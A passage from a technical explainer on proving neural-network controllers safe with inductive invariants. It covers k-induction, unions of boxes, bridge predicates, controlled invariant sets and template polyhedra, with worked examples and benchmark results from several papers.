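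The same argument shows that a map that rotates by any angle θ and shrinks by a factor λ has an inductive parallelogram only if λ(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) ≤ 1. Under that condition an axis-aligned square centered at the origin is also inductive, so tilting never helps with such maps. A 45-degree rotation requires λ ≤ 0.707, but the rotating system has λ = 0.8, so it has no inductive parallelogram.

### Checking two steps at once

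It is possible to keep the box and change the check instead. Two steps of the rotating system turn the plane by 90 degrees and shrink it by 0.64:

(x, y) → 0.64 · (−y, x).

They map the Safe box, |x|, |y| ≤ 1, to the box of half-width 0.64. This lets us prove by induction that every state is safe. The initial states and their successors are safe because they lie in boxes of half-width 0.4 and 0.4525, and whenever two consecutive states are safe, the next one is too.

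This method is called k-induction, here with k = 2. Its premise is that k consecutive states satisfy the property, and ordinary induction is the case k = 1. The corner (1, 1), which made the one-step check fail, is no longer a counterexample, because its successor (0, 1.131) is unsafe and the two states together violate the premise.

Behind this proof is an ordinary inductive invariant of another shape. Take the states that are safe and whose successors are also safe. For the rotating system, they satisfy

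|x|, |y| ≤ 1 and |x − y|, |x + y| ≤ 1.768,

which describes the Safe square with its corners cut off. No single step leaves this octagon. The two-step check uses it without anyone having to write it down.

The drawback is that the query contains the network twice. Simple interval bounds fail on it because they enclose the output of each step in a box, whose half-width is 1.131 after the first step and 1.28 after the second. A verifier that splits on neurons can do better. The signs of x, y, x − y and x + y determine which of the eight neurons in the two copies are active. These signs divide the square into eight triangles, and on each one the two copies together compute exactly 0.64 · (−y, x).

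Longer premises need more copies of the network. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), the properties concern the network's outputs, so the query also needs a copy for the last state, which makes k + 1 in total. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) treats k steps under noise as a function of the state and k separate noise vectors, so each further step also adds inputs.

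Increasing k does not always help. If a system rotated the state by one radian per step without shrinking it, then for every k some state at a distance slightly more than 1 from the origin would stay in the Safe square for k steps and leave it on the next. A disc would still prove that system safe.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the running time of k-induction with their tool whiRL 2.0. One of their test systems, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has 48 hidden neurons and 30 inputs, three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. They proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent, and eventually lowers it if they remain poor. To prove such a property, the verifier shows that no k consecutive states all lack the desired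 reaction. This took a few seconds with k = 2 for the first property and about four and a half hours with k = 5 for the second.

Aurora's input is a sliding window of ten time steps, and consecutive windows share nine of them. The five windows in the five-step query therefore contain 42 different numbers instead of 150, which makes the query smaller than it would be if its copies had independent inputs.

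### When a single bound is enough

whiRL 2.0 also infers invariants, in a form even simpler than a box. The user chooses an output property and marks the relevant inputs, and the tool looks for a single bound, either on the output or on a group of inputs. For Aurora, Amir and colleagues first fixed the inputs to excellent conditions and searched for a limit on how sharply the network could still cut the sending rate. They then considered poor conditions, where data arrives more slowly than the computer sends it. The tool searched for a threshold such that Aurora always slows down if the ratio of the sending rate to the arrival rate has been above it in all ten time steps, up to a maximum that the user sets. Each search took a few seconds.

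The searches are fast because the properties are monotone in the bound. Restricting the inputs further can only remove counterexamples, so the verifier's result changes once, from "counterexample" to "none", and binary search can find that point. Inductiveness is not monotone in the size of the candidate, because a larger candidate allows more successors but also has more states to check. In the continuous-time example above, squares of half-width less than 0.1 fail and larger ones pass, and if the controller had limited force, very large ones might fail again. A box also has 2n bounds to adjust, while each of these searches adjusts only one.

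Aurora is a congestion controller and should recover from any situation, so Amir and colleagues treat every state as an initial state. A safety property must then hold at every state, and since each state includes the network's output, one query about one copy of the network decides it. The query does not need to model the environment, and the inductiveness check is trivial because no state violates the bound. This shortcut does not work for a car that is safe only from some starting positions, or for the rotating system, where unsafe states exist and the proof must show that the system never reaches them.

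## Unions of boxes

Two overlapping boxes together prove the rotating system safe, although no single box or parallelogram can. The wide box is |x| ≤ 0.8, |y| ≤ 0.57, and the tall box is |x| ≤ 0.57, |y| ≤ 0.8. Their union is a cross that contains Init (half-width 0.4) and lies within Safe (half-width 1).

No step leaves the cross. The cross contains the whole disc of radius 0.8 around the origin, because a point in that disc has no coordinate larger than 0.8 in size, and its coordinates cannot both be larger than 0.57 in size without putting it more than 0.57 · √2 ≈ 0.806 from the origin. The farthest points of the cross from the origin are corners such as (0.8, 0.57), at a distance just under 0.983. Each step multiplies a state's distance from the origin by 0.8, so every successor of a state in the cross is within 0.787 of the origin, and therefore in the cross.

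### Checking the cross with interval bounds

A verifier bounds the successors of one box at a time, rather than working with discs. Over the wide box, x − y and x + y both range from −1.37 to 1.37, so interval bounds enclose the successors in a square of half-width 0.5657 · 1.37 = 0.775. The corners of that square are outside the cross, so the check fails. The failure comes from imprecise bounds, since the true successors form a tilted rectangle that stays away from those corners.

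One cut does not fix it. On the right half of the wide box, x − y and x + y both range from −0.57 to 1.37, and the bounds still include the corner (0.775, 0.775). Cutting the box into its four quadrants does work:

| Quadrant of the wide box | Bounds on x′ | Bounds on y′ | Successors lie in |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | −0.323 to 0.453 | 0 to 0.775 | tall box |
| x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 to 0.775 | −0.323 to 0.453 | wide box |
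| x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | −0.775 to 0 | −0.453 to 0.323 | wide box |
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −0.453 to 0.323 | −0.775 to 0 | tall box |

Rotating the wide box by 90 degrees gives the tall box, and rotating before a step has the same result as rotating after it. The quadrants of the tall box therefore pass too, and eight interval computations complete the proof.

Each quadrant lands inside one of the two boxes, which helps because the target that Song and colleagues describe for α,β-CROWN is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Such a list can express a box but not a cross, so the user has to specify one box for each piece to land in. If a piece lands partly in each box, the user has to cut it again or use the "or" conditions that the tool also accepts.

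The numbers 0.8 and 0.57 leave some room. A cross whose arms have half-length a and half-width b is inductive exactly when

0.5657 · (a + b) ≤ a and 0.5657 · a ≤ b.

The first condition keeps the successors within the length of the arms, and the second keeps them out of the notches between the arms. Any ratio b/a from 0.566 to 0.767 satisfies both. If the map has a factor q in place of 0.5657, a suitable ratio exists only if q² + q ≤ 1, which means q ≤ 0.618.

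*An Algorithm Inspired by Constraint Solvers to Infer Inductive Invariants* (Miné, Breck and Reps, 2016) uses the same rotation with q = 0.68. This system shrinks distances by a factor of only 0.962 per step, and no cross of this kind is inductive for it. The paper's inductive invariant is a larger set of boxes with a jagged outline.

### When a finite union exists

The argument with the two discs works for many other systems. If K is a closed and bounded set and f is a continuous map that sends K into the interior of K, then some finite union of boxes is inductive.

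To prove this, look at f(K), the set of all successors of states in K. It is closed and bounded because K is and f is continuous. It also lies in the interior of K, so there is a gap of some width δ > 0 between f(K) and everything outside K. Lay a grid over the space with cells so small that their diagonal is less than δ, and let U be the union of all cells that touch f(K). There are finitely many of them, and none reaches across the gap, so

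f(K) ⊆ U ⊆ K.

Every state in U is in K, so its successor is in f(K), and therefore in U.

For a safety proof, K should contain Init and lie within Safe. The cells around f(K) may miss some initial states, but if Init is a box or a finite union of boxes, we can add it to U. The larger union is still inside K, so its successors still land in U. In the rotating system, K can be the disc of radius 1, which f maps onto the disc of radius 0.8. The cross contains the smaller disc and lies inside the larger one, so its two boxes can replace the grid cells.

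A verifier can also confirm such a union if we leave some of the gap free. If U includes all cells within δ/2 of f(K), and the cells are small enough to stay inside K, then every state in U has its successor strictly inside U. By the result of Ye and colleagues from the previous section, small enough pieces around such a state pass the check. Because U is closed and bounded, one piece size works for all its states, so splitting ends after finitely many cuts.

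Without a gap the argument fails, and for some systems no finite union of boxes works at all.

### The number of boxes in higher dimensions

The existence proof gives no useful limit on the number of boxes. A grid with m cells along each axis has mⁿ cells in n dimensions. Boxes of different sizes can cover a set with fewer boxes than a grid, but in some cases even the smallest number needed grows exponentially with n.

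In one example, the system can jump from any state within distance 1 of the origin to any state within distance 0.8 of the origin, and from everywhere else it moves to an unsafe state. Any nonempty inductive invariant must then contain the whole ball of radius 0.8 and stay inside the ball of radius 1.

A box inside the larger ball has a diagonal of at most 2. Among boxes with that diagonal, the cube with sides 2/√n has the largest volume. Dividing the volume of the smaller ball by the volume of this cube gives a minimum number of boxes:

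| Dimensions | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes needed, at least | 2 | 5 | 27 | 2,906 | 6.5 billion |

The lower bound on the number of boxes needed to fill an n-dimensional ball grows roughly like 1.65ⁿ. In high dimensions, most of the ball lies far from any one box inside it, so each box covers a tiny share. The true number is larger than this bound because the boxes have to overlap or shrink near the ball's surface.

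Some systems with many variables avoid this growth because they have an inductive box. Others have a structure that the user can exploit. For example, five independent copies of the rotating system form a system with ten variables, and combining their five crosses gives a union of 2⁵ = 32 boxes. The user can instead check each copy separately, using two boxes per copy.

### Bridge predicates

Boxes can also multiply inside a proof whose candidate is a single box. Zhou and Tripakis wanted to give the network to a neural network verifier and the environment to an SMT solver. To connect the two halves they use a bridge predicate, a condition on the state s and the action a with two properties:

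- If s is in the candidate and a is the network's output at s, then Bridge holds.
- If Bridge holds and the environment moves from s to s′ under a, then s′ is in the candidate.

Together these imply that the candidate is inductive. The first concerns only the network, and the second only the environment.

It may seem simpler to put the condition on the action alone, but the counter from the first section rules this out. Any condition that covers both of its network's actions, −1 and 1, also allows −1 at the state 3 and so a step to 4. The following bridge works because it ties the action to the state:

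(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1).

For an inductive candidate, a bridge over state and action always exists. In the worst case, it is the statement that s is in the candidate and a is the network's output at s. That bridge is useless in practice, because the SMT solver would have to reason about the whole network again. Zhou and Tripakis instead build bridges of the form

(p₁ and ψ₁) or (p₂ and ψ₂) or … or (pₙ and ψₙ),

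where the pieces p₁, …, pₙ cover the candidate and each ψᵢ gives bounds on the network's outputs over pᵢ. The first property then holds automatically. The second breaks up into one small question per piece, and in the slides for their talk Zhou and Tripakis point out that a computer can answer these in parallel.

Take the controller a = −0.5x with the environment x′ = x + a and the candidate −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. With only one piece, a lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x′ could be as large as 1.5. If we cut at zero, the bridge becomes

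(−1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ a ≤ 0.5) or (0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ a ≤ 0).

Then x′ lies between −0.5 and 1 on the right piece and between −1 and 0.5 on the left piece, which completes the proof. A combined graph of the network and environment needs no cut here, but the bridge discards the relation between x and a within each piece and therefore needs more pieces.

### The split-and-check algorithm

The algorithm finds the pieces by trial, using the SMT solver Z3 and AutoLiRPA, the library that computes bounds inside α,β-CROWN. It keeps a queue of pieces that still need checking, which at first contains only the whole candidate.

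1. Take a piece p from the queue and let AutoLiRPA bound the network's outputs over it.
2. Ask Z3 whether every successor that these bounds allow is in the candidate. If so, add p and its bounds to the bridge.
3. If not, ask Z3 whether every such successor is outside the candidate. If so, stop and report that the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither is true, cut p in half along each dimension and put the parts in the queue.

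When the queue is empty, the candidate is inductive and the bridge is the proof.

Step 3 lets the algorithm reject a bad candidate. It is sound because p is part of the candidate and every state has at least one successor, so the algorithm has found states in the candidate from which the system leaves it. Without this step, the algorithm would keep cutting a bad candidate forever, searching for a bridge that does not exist.

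How reliably step 3 works depends on the environment. In a deterministic system with continuous dynamics and a box as its candidate, the states that leave the candidate fill at least a small region. The algorithm eventually reaches a piece of that region small enough to meet the condition in step 3, provided the bounds tighten as pieces shrink and it takes pieces in the order they entered the queue. In a nondeterministic system, one state may have some successors inside the candidate and others outside. A single outside successor makes the candidate non-inductive, but step 3 requires all successors to be outside. If every state with a successor outside the candidate also has one inside, neither test ever succeeds on a piece containing such a state.

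Zhou and Tripakis therefore do not guarantee termination. Even a valid candidate can prevent termination if successors reach its boundary and the bounds always overshoot slightly, as the interval bounds did on the two-neuron system.

### The maze experiments

The test system is the two-dimensional maze from the first section. The network takes the point's position (x, y) and outputs (a, b), and the environment computes x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b. The point starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and should reach a target near the upper right corner. The point is safe while 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. The candidate invariant is the slightly smaller box 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95.

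In a second version, the environment multiplies each movement by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for each version, each with two layers, and compared their algorithm with a monolithic check, in which Z3 receives the network and environment as one formula. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

| Neurons per layer | Monolithic | Split-and-check | Splits | Monolithic, noisy | Split-and-check, noisy | Splits, noisy |
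|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 12 | 39.73 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 40 | 113.69 | 0.70 | 13 | 296.61 | 0.66 | 13 |
| 48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 10 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | 8 | time limit | 0.46 | 9 |
| 64 | time limit | 0.76 | 15 | time limit | 0.61 | 12 |
| 128 | time limit | 2.21 (not inductive) | 64 | time limit | 1.43 | 28 |
| 256 | time limit | 1.68 | 27 | time limit | 1.18 | 23 |
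| 512 | time limit | 3.04 | 60 | time limit | 2.30 | 45 |
| 1,024 | time limit | 1.94 | 38 | time limit | 5.23 | 102 |

The algorithm terminated on all 18 systems. It proved that the candidate was inductive for 17 and not inductive for the noise-free network with 128 neurons per layer. At 56 neurons per layer, it was almost 2,900 times as fast as the monolithic check.

The size of a proof depends on the number of splits. Each split replaces one piece with four, so 12 splits produce 49 pieces, of which 12 fail and 37 end up in the bridge. That takes 49 calls to AutoLiRPA, one for each piece, and 61 to Z3, one for each piece and a second for each failure. A larger network does not always need more splits. The noise-free network with 1,024 neurons per layer needed 38, fewer than the one with 512. The shape of the function near the edge of the candidate probably matters more than the number of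 neurons.

These results provide little evidence about the expressiveness of unions of boxes. Zhou and Tripakis chose unions of boxes for their candidates because neural network verifiers accept boxes as input regions. But the only candidate they tested was a single box, which they supplied by hand and used for every network. The experiments show how well splitting works for checking a box, but they include no system that needs more than one box, as the rotating system does. Zhou and Tripakis leave the automatic search for candidates to future work.

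### Searching for the boxes

Miné and colleagues had already published a way to find unions of boxes for computer programs with numerical loops. They start from the set they want to prove safe and refine it. They keep a box if all its successors lie in the current union, discard it if all its successors lie outside, and cut it in two if some lie inside and some outside. Discarding a box can leave a kept box with successors outside the union, so they repeat the rules until the union is inductive or the search fails.

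One of their test programs is a digital filter with two stored values, s₀ and s₁. Each step computes

s₀′ = 1.5s₀ − 0.7s₁ + w, s₁′ = s₀,

where w is any number between −0.1 and 0.1 and can stand for rounding errors. Both values start between −0.1 and 0.1, and the goal is to prove that they stay between −4 and 4. No single box is inductive. The search took 76 milliseconds and returned 181 boxes that do not overlap and whose outline resembles an ellipse.

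Control theory predicts an ellipse for such a filter, and the developers of Astrée, a tool that analyses aerospace software, had added a special form of invariant to handle it. Miné and colleagues did not need this knowledge, but their 181 boxes take 724 numbers to describe, compared with three for an ellipse centred at the origin.

The basic search can fail to find an inductive invariant even when one exists. Miné and colleagues therefore added a slower mode that is guaranteed to find an inductive union of the boxes available to the search, if such a union exists and box computations are precise enough to prove it inductive.

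### Controlled invariant sets

In a related problem, the controller is not fixed in advance. A set is controlled invariant if, for every state in it, some allowed action leads to a successor that is also in the set. An inductive invariant must instead contain the successor that the actual controller produces from each state in it.

In the system x′ = 2x + u, the controller may choose any u between −1 and 1, and the state must stay between −2 and 2. From x = 1, the action u = −1 leads back to 1. Repeating that action from x = 1.1 leads to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6, and any other action makes the state grow faster. The largest controlled invariant set is therefore |x| ≤ 1. A particular controller may still leave this set. One that always outputs 0 moves the state from 0.6 to 1.2, after which no sequence of actions can keep it between −2 and 2.

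A largest controlled invariant set always exists, because the union of any number of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant. Unions of boxes are well suited to finding it, since combining two of them gives another union of boxes.

The set contains every inductive invariant of every controller that uses the allowed actions and keeps to the allowed states. If an initial state is outside the set, no such controller is safe from there, so searching for an invariant that includes that state is pointless. The set also supports a safety filter, which lets the network act if the next state will stay in the set and otherwise substitutes a safe action.

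### Integer programming on a grid

*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes control invariant sets for systems where a ReLU network predicts the next state from the current state and action. The network models the environment, and the search supplies the controller.

The algorithm starts with a union of safe boxes. For each box, it searches for a single action that sends every state in the box into the current union. If it finds none, it splits the box in two and tries again on each half, down to a fixed minimum size, and discards the smallest boxes that still fail. It repeats this with the remaining union until nothing changes.

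Requiring one action per box is stricter than controlled invariance, which allows a different action for each state. In the example above, no single action works for the whole box |x| ≤ 1, because the box has length 2 and its successors under any one action span an interval of length 4. The action −1 works on the right half and 1 works on the left half.

Li, Wei and colleagues find the action by writing interval bound propagation as a mixed-integer linear program whose variables include the action and the upper and lower bounds on each neuron's input. Three binary variables for each neuron record whether its input range is negative, positive or includes both signs, and further binary variables exclude the successors from the regions outside the current union. Before calling the solver, they compute interval bounds over all actions at once, which takes little computation, and skip the box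 if even those bounds do not reach the union.

Each program grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Every round except the last removes at least one cell, so the search takes at most one more round than there are cells.

In their experiment, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide drives at 6 metres per second and must stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The two state variables are the sideways positions of its rear and front, and a network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons predicts their next values. With a steering limit of 5 degrees and a grid of 32 by 32 cells, the search took 27 rounds, far below the maximum of 1,025. It called the solver 5,478 times at an average of 0.0765 seconds per call, or about seven minutes. A grid of 64 by 64 cells gave a larger set after 48 rounds. When the car could steer by up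 to 20 degrees, the entire safe box was controlled invariant.

The search also records a safe action for each box, which can serve as a backup controller. Li, Wei and colleagues then ran a planner that looks five steps ahead and must keep the next state in the set. Such a planner always has a solution if it starts in the set, and it took 0.0074 seconds per decision on average. The guarantee applies to the network's predictions but not to the equations of motion that the network approximates, because the proof does not account for the difference between them.

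### Inner and outer pavings

Ye and colleagues replaced the integer programs with a short list of actions to try. Their systems add a neural network to a known formula, and the network may use smooth activation functions, which the integer programs of Li, Wei and colleagues cannot represent exactly. For each box, Ye and colleagues bound the next state above and below by linear functions of the action.

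In the earlier example x′ = 2x + u, with the current union |x| ≤ 1, the successors of the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 range from u to 1 + u. The result of the containment test can change only when one of these ends crosses −1 or 1, which for allowed actions strictly between −1 and 1 happens only at u = 0. It is therefore enough to test one action on each side of 0, such as −0.5, which passes, and 0.5, which fails. With several action variables, the crossings are planes that divide the action space into regions, and testing one action per region is enough.

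The method saves time by not testing actions on the borders between regions, but this makes it discard slightly more than necessary. For example, the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 passes only with the extreme action −1, so the method splits the box and eventually discards a thin layer at its edge.

The result is a paving, a division of the allowed states into boxes that overlap only at their edges. Each box belongs to one of three groups:

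- The inner approximation is a union of boxes that is itself controlled invariant.
- The outside boxes contain no state of the largest controlled invariant set. The method marks a box as outside if every action leads out of the allowed states or into boxes that it has already marked.
- The remaining boxes are undetermined.

For x′ = 2x + u with cells of width 1/8, this procedure gives |x| ≤ 0.875 as the inner approximation and marks |x| > 1.125 as outside. The true boundary, |x| = 1, lies in the undetermined strip between them.

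Ye and colleagues prove that both computations end and give correct results at any resolution. They also prove that small enough boxes around a state pass if some action takes that state strictly inside the current union. This convergence result covers only a single step, so it does not imply that the inner approximation approaches the largest controlled invariant set as the cells shrink. They leave the size of the error to future work. In their examples, the undetermined region shrank with each refinement.

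They repeated the lane-keeping experiment with their own network of the same size. The times, in seconds, are for the inner approximation:

| Cells per side | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering up to 5 degrees | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 3.81 |
| Steering up to 10 degrees | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

At 32 cells per side and 5 degrees, this is about a thousand times as fast as the integer programs, which took seven minutes. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since Ye and colleagues used a graphics processor and Li, Wei and colleagues did not. The finest grid has 1,024 times as many cells as the coarsest but took only eleven times as long to compute. Large boxes can pass without being cut, so most of the small ones are probably near the boundary of the set.

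In a harder example, an object drifts in a turbulent two-dimensional flow, with a weak motor that can push it in any direction. A network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons models the flow. Computing the inner approximation took 79.5 seconds with 1,024 cells per side, 245.1 seconds with 2,048 and 2,056.3 seconds with 4,096. The last increase quadrupled the total number of cells but multiplied the time by more than eight.

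The maze, filter, lane-keeping and flow examples all have two state variables. With six variables, even the coarsest resolution used for lane keeping, 32 cells per side, would give about a billion cells. Both groups suggest parallel computing, which reduces the running time, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

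## Polyhedra with fixed facet directions

A box bounds each state variable separately, so it cannot express that two cars stay at least 5 metres apart wherever they are on the road. A template polyhedron can, because it also bounds chosen combinations of variables, such as the difference between two positions. The user fixes the combinations in advance, so the computer only has to find the bounds.

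### Templates and support functions

A template is a finite set Δ of directions. A direction δ is a vector with one coefficient for each state variable, and δ · x is the corresponding combination of the variables of the state x. A template polyhedron is a set of the form

{x : δ · x ≤ c(δ) for every δ in Δ}.

The numbers c(δ) are its offsets. An infinite offset means that there is no bound in that direction.

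The support function of a set X gives the tightest offset in each direction:

ρ(δ) = the largest value of δ · x over all x in X

(or the smallest upper bound, if no state attains the largest value). With these offsets we get the smallest template polyhedron that contains X.

Boxes are the special case with 2n directions, one for the upper and one for the lower bound of each variable. Octagons add the sums and differences of all pairs of variables, which makes 2n² directions in total. They are called octagons because they have at most eight edges in the plane. For example, the smallest box around the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the unit square, but the smallest octagon is the segment itself, because the upper and lower bounds on x − y are both 0.

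*Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming* (Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna, 2005) proposed template polyhedra as a compromise between boxes and general polyhedra, which can require exponentially growing computation. If the system is linear, each offset is the solution of a linear program, and the number of linear programs grows only polynomially. Analyzing the paper's largest test program, which had 52 variables, took 433 seconds and required solving 216,600 linear programs. Octagons do not need linear programming. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* (Miné) gives graph algorithms for them that use quadratic memory and cubic time in the number of variables.

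Testing whether one template polyhedron contains another with the same template takes one comparison per direction, provided the inner one's offsets are tight. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then x − y never exceeds 2, so adding the bound x − y ≤ 3 gives the same set as adding x − y ≤ 2. Splitting is also simple because cutting along any template direction gives two polyhedra with the same template.

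### An octagon for the rotating system

The rotating system has no inductive box or parallelogram, but it has an inductive octagon:

|x|, |y| ≤ 1 and |x + y|, |x − y| ≤ 1.414.

The next state has x′ = 0.5657 · (x − y) and y′ = 0.5657 · (x + y), so |x′| and |y′| are at most 0.5657 · 1.414 = 0.8. The sum x′ + y′ equals 1.131x and the difference x′ − y′ equals −1.131y, so both have absolute value at most 1.131 = 0.8 · 1.414. Each step therefore rotates the octagon onto itself and scales it by 0.8. The octagon contains Init, where |x + y| and |x − y| are at most 0.8, and lies within Safe.

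The bound 1.414 could be anything from 1.131 to 1.768. The largest value gives the octagon behind the two-step induction proof for this system.

A box fails here because bounding x′ requires a bound on x − y, and the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1 only implies that x − y is at most 2. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues turn this observation into a rule for choosing directions. If a step multiplies the state by a matrix A, then

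δ · (Ax) = (Aᵀδ) · x,

so a bound in direction δ after the step needs a bound in direction Aᵀδ before it. They call Aᵀδ the support vector of δ. In the rotating system, the support vectors of x and y are multiples of x − y and x + y, and the support vectors of those are multiples of y and x again. The rule therefore produces exactly the octagon's directions and stops.

For a rotation by one radian, the rule would keep producing new directions forever. A regular polygon with k sides is still invariant if each step multiplies distances from the centre by at most cos(π/k). The polygon's corners are 1/cos(π/k) times as far from the centre as its sides, so every successor then lands inside the largest circle that fits in the polygon, whatever the angle of rotation. The factor may be at most 0.707 with 4 sides and 0.924 with 8 sides. By this condition, a factor of 0.99 needs at least 23 sides.

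### Successors with a network in the loop

A ReLU network makes the system nonlinear, so a linear program no longer gives the tightest offsets. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses mixed-integer linear programs instead. The network scores a few possible actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. The environment may switch between several linear rules, such as one for a ball in the air and another for when it hits the ground.

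Each program concerns one polyhedron P, one action a, one rule f and one direction δ. It maximizes δ · x′ under three conditions:

- The state x is in P, and the rule f applies there.
- The network scores a at least as high as every other action when it observes x.
- The next state x′ is f(x, a) plus an allowed disturbance.

Two actions, one rule and eight directions give 16 programs per polyhedron. The eight results for one action are the offsets of a new polyhedron. One polyhedron can therefore have several successors, and the method works with unions of polyhedra.

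The programs encode each neuron with a binary variable b and a large constant M. If s is the neuron's input and z its output, the constraints are

0 ≤ z − s ≤ M · b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − b).

When b = 0, the constraints require z = s and s ≥ 0. When b = 1, they require z = 0 and −M ≤ s ≤ 0. Together, the two cases describe exactly the function z = ReLU(s), provided that no neuron's input or output exceeds M in absolute value. This big-M encoding keeps the link between state and action, which the counterexample showed to be essential. It needs one binary variable per neuron, so in the worst case the solver has to try exponentially many combinations.

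A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain a sine or a product of two variables, so Bacci and colleagues replace nonlinear equations with tables. They draw a box around the variables that occur in the nonlinear equations, cut it into cells, and use interval arithmetic to bound the result on each cell. For sin θ with θ between 0 and 0.2, a table with two rows would contain:

| θ | sin θ |
|---|---|
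| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.100 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.099 to 0.199 |

One additional binary variable per row selects the row that applies. Smaller cells give better bounds but a larger mixed-integer program. The template must bound every variable in the table, because otherwise there is no box to divide into cells. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes a newer mixed-integer encoding of nonlinear dynamics that is faster and more precise than existing tools, but applies it to reachability over a limited number of steps.

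### When the search stops

The method starts with X₀, the set of initial states, and needs no candidate invariant. It computes enclosures X₁, X₂ and so on, each containing all successors of the states in the previous set. After each step it checks whether the newest set Xₖ lies in the union of X₀, …, Xₖ₋₁. If it does, and none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the method stops, having proved the system safe.

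That union is an inductive invariant. It contains the initial states, and every successor of a state in Xᵢ lies in Xᵢ₊₁, which is either one of the sets in the union or, if Xᵢ is the last of them, contained in the union. The sets do not have to shrink or converge, as long as the newest one is contained in the union of the earlier ones.

The search can fail in two ways. If some Xₖ contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure may include states the system cannot reach. If every new set adds new states, the search never ends.

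### Three benchmarks

Bacci and colleagues trained agents for three tasks and limited each verification run to 300 seconds. The agents' networks have two hidden layers, each with 32 neurons for the ball task and 64 for the other two.

In the first task, a ball starts 7 to 10 metres above the ground and loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce. The agent can hit it downward and must keep it bouncing. In the second task, cruise control, the agent's car follows a car driving at a constant 28 metres per second. The agent can only speed up or slow down at 1 metre per second squared, and must never reach the car in front. In the third task, cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it within 12 degrees of upright.

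| Task | Template | Agents proved safe | Steps until the search closed | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | hand-made | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | hand-made | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | hand-made | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
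| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | hand-made | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

The last three columns are averages over the successful runs. Using boxes or octagons, Bacci and colleagues proved none of the agents safe in cruise control or cart-pole. They also tried a simpler method that first computes, from the network alone, the range of observations that can lead to each action, but it failed on every agent.

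Most agents may stop being safe when the sensors are slightly wrong, as Bacci and colleagues infer from the drop from 20 agents to 5, but a failed run does not show whether an agent is safe. The sensor error also makes every enclosure larger, which could by itself cause spurious contact with unsafe states or a timeout.

The printed starting values for cruise control cannot be right. They allow the agent's car to start 30 metres behind the other car while driving 8 metres per second faster. Matching speeds then takes 8 seconds of full braking, during which the gap shrinks by 32 metres, so every agent would crash. The successful proofs must have used different starting values.

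The cart-pole template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity. It does not constrain the cart's position or speed, so the proofs do not show that the cart stays on a track. The proofs also depend on the constant M. Bacci and colleagues list the cart's position among the network's inputs, and a far-off position can push a neuron's input beyond any fixed M. The program then treats that state as impossible instead of checking it, although Bacci and colleagues say that M puts no bound on the states.

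### How octagons fail at cruise control

The six variables in the cruise control task are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Boxes fail because they do not preserve the distance between the cars. Suppose the front car is between 40 and 50 metres along the road and the agent's car is always 20 metres behind it. The smallest box has the agent's car between 20 and 30 metres, so it also contains states where the cars are only 10 metres apart. The next enclosure has to cover what the network does at those distances too. The error grows with each step until the box contains a crash.

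Octagons bound the difference between the two cars' positions, so they preserve the distance and exclude the crash. But they also bound each car's own position. The front car moves 2.8 metres in each 0.1-second step, so every new octagon contains positions farther down the road than any before it and never lies in the union of the earlier ones. The search therefore never terminates. Changing the controller would not help, because it does not affect the front car's motion.

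The hand-made template bounds only four quantities from above and below: the acceleration of the agent's car, the speed of the front car, the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the distance between them. It does not track where the cars are on the road, so once the distances and speeds repeat, the new polyhedra lie inside old ones and the search terminates.

All eight of these directions also belong to the octagon template, which has 72 directions for six variables. Every set that the hand-made template can describe is therefore an octagon with 64 infinite offsets, so octagons can express the invariant. The octagon search never ends because the method always computes the tightest offset, and the tightest bound on the front car's position is finite after any finite number of steps. Loose enclosures are not the cause. Adding directions to a template can thus prevent a proof that succeeds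 with fewer directions.

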